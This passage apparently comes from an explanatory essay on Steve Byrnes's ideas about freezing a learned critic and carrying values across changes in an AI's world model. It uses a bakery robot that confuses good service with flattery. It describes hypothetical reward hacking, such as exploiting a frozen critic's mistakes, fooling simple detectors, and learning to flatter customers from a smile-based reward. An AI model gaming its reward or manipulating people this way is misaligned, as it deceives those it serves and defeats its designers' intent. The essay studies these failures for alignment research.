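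Leaving the reward on after freezing the critic lets the machine respond sensibly to foods it first encounters after the freeze. It also lets in errors in the reward, which were one reason to freeze the critic, so whether the designer would want this depends on how much she trusts the reward. If she switches the reward off too, the only remaining source of valence is the frozen critic's estimate, and the world model will sort new things by the values the critic learned before the freeze.

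Valence also affects which thoughts a mind pursues. Someone working out how to open a coconut enjoys the search, because every idea she considers includes the pleasant prospect of an open coconut. Someone looking for reasons her own design might fail has an unpleasant prospect in mind throughout, so she tends to give up early. People can overcome this. Most check honestly whether they packed an umbrella because they have been caught in the rain, and Byrnes also recommends taking pride in looking for one's own mistakes. Both remedies require new likes and dislikes, which might be harder for a machine with a frozen critic to acquire. If it disliked finding flaws in its plans when the critic was frozen, it could keep that bias.

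It is uncertain whether the brain treats valence as a sense. A reader of the LessWrong post thought that the brain could form the same categories without sensing valence, as long as the system that produces thoughts could observe its own output. The same reader warned that feeding a control signal back in as an input can have unexpected effects. An engineer could leave this input out of a machine. Byrnes expects that desires would still influence beliefs to some extent, and that preventing this completely would badly damage the machine's competence.

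### What the remedies give up

The designer could freeze the features along with the critic. The reader who brought up the Egyptians called this "pure conservatism" and wondered whether any other general solution existed for truly new situations. The machine could still learn if she kept a frozen copy of the old world model for the critic and let a second copy keep learning and make the predictions. The bakery machine would then value good service and flattery at 2 each indefinitely.

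The machine's values would keep the meaning they had at the freeze, including the confusion between service and flattery. Although the machine would know the difference, its critic couldn't use that knowledge. The frozen copy would also have to interpret scenes unlike anything it had learned from, and might mistake a mannequin with a painted smile for a pleased customer. A machine that planned well could find and exploit such mistakes. In practice, the learning model would also have to express its predictions in a form the frozen copy could process, such as images.

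The designer could also let the features change and adjust the weights to match. This would mean storing a set of situations with their old values and, after each major change in the world model, choosing new weights that reproduce those values as closely as possible. If the new features are only a rescaled or remixed version of the old ones, the new weights can reproduce the old values exactly. For example, when the feature for a pleased customer shrank to 0.5, a weight of 4 would restore the value of 2.

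Translating a value is harder when one concept splits into two. If the stored situations include only customers who were well served and customers who were flattered, the new weights are 2 and 2, and the machine still values flattery as much as good service. If they also include customers who were both, whom the old critic also valued at 2, no pair of weights fits all three kinds. With one example of each, the pair with the smallest total squared error is 1.33 and 1.33. A customer who is both well served and flattered then has a value of 2.67 instead of 2, so the machine has a new reason to flatter customers it already serves well.

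Translation also doesn't determine which half of a split concept the designer meant. She could tell the machine that she meant good service. But a machine that learns quickly may revise thousands of concepts, including some she has no words for, and it would have to wait for her answers or guess them.

In recent work, Byrnes favors letting rewards attach values to new concepts, as he thinks human social instincts do. Suppose the two new features start with weights of zero, the reward is 2 for good service and 0 for flattery, and each update corrects half the error. The weight on good service rises to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, while the weight on flattery stays at zero. The machine ends close to the first row of the table without anyone having to translate anything. But if the reward comes from a camera that detects smiles, both weights rise towards 2. The designer has given up the freeze, at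 least for new concepts, and the result is only as good as the reward. She could keep the old weights fixed and update only the new ones, but less and less of the machine's behavior would depend on the fixed weights as it replaced its old concepts.

One compromise is to update values only in chosen situations, as in Byrnes's account of compassion, where learning pauses when nobody is present. The bakery machine might update its values only when a customer came back a week later and said whether the bread had been good. Flattered customers who never returned would cause no updates, so the value of flattery would stay at zero. But the machine would learn nothing from its other customers, including those who stayed away because the bread was bad.

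The machine also has to recognize the chosen situations. If it does this with a learned concept, such as "a customer is giving an honest opinion", that concept can shift like any other, and the machine may start updating its values at the wrong times. Byrnes's version for the brain avoids this problem by relying on innate detectors, which stay the same while the world model learns. A designer could build similar detectors into a machine, but they would have to be simple enough to work without the world model, which would make them easier to fool.
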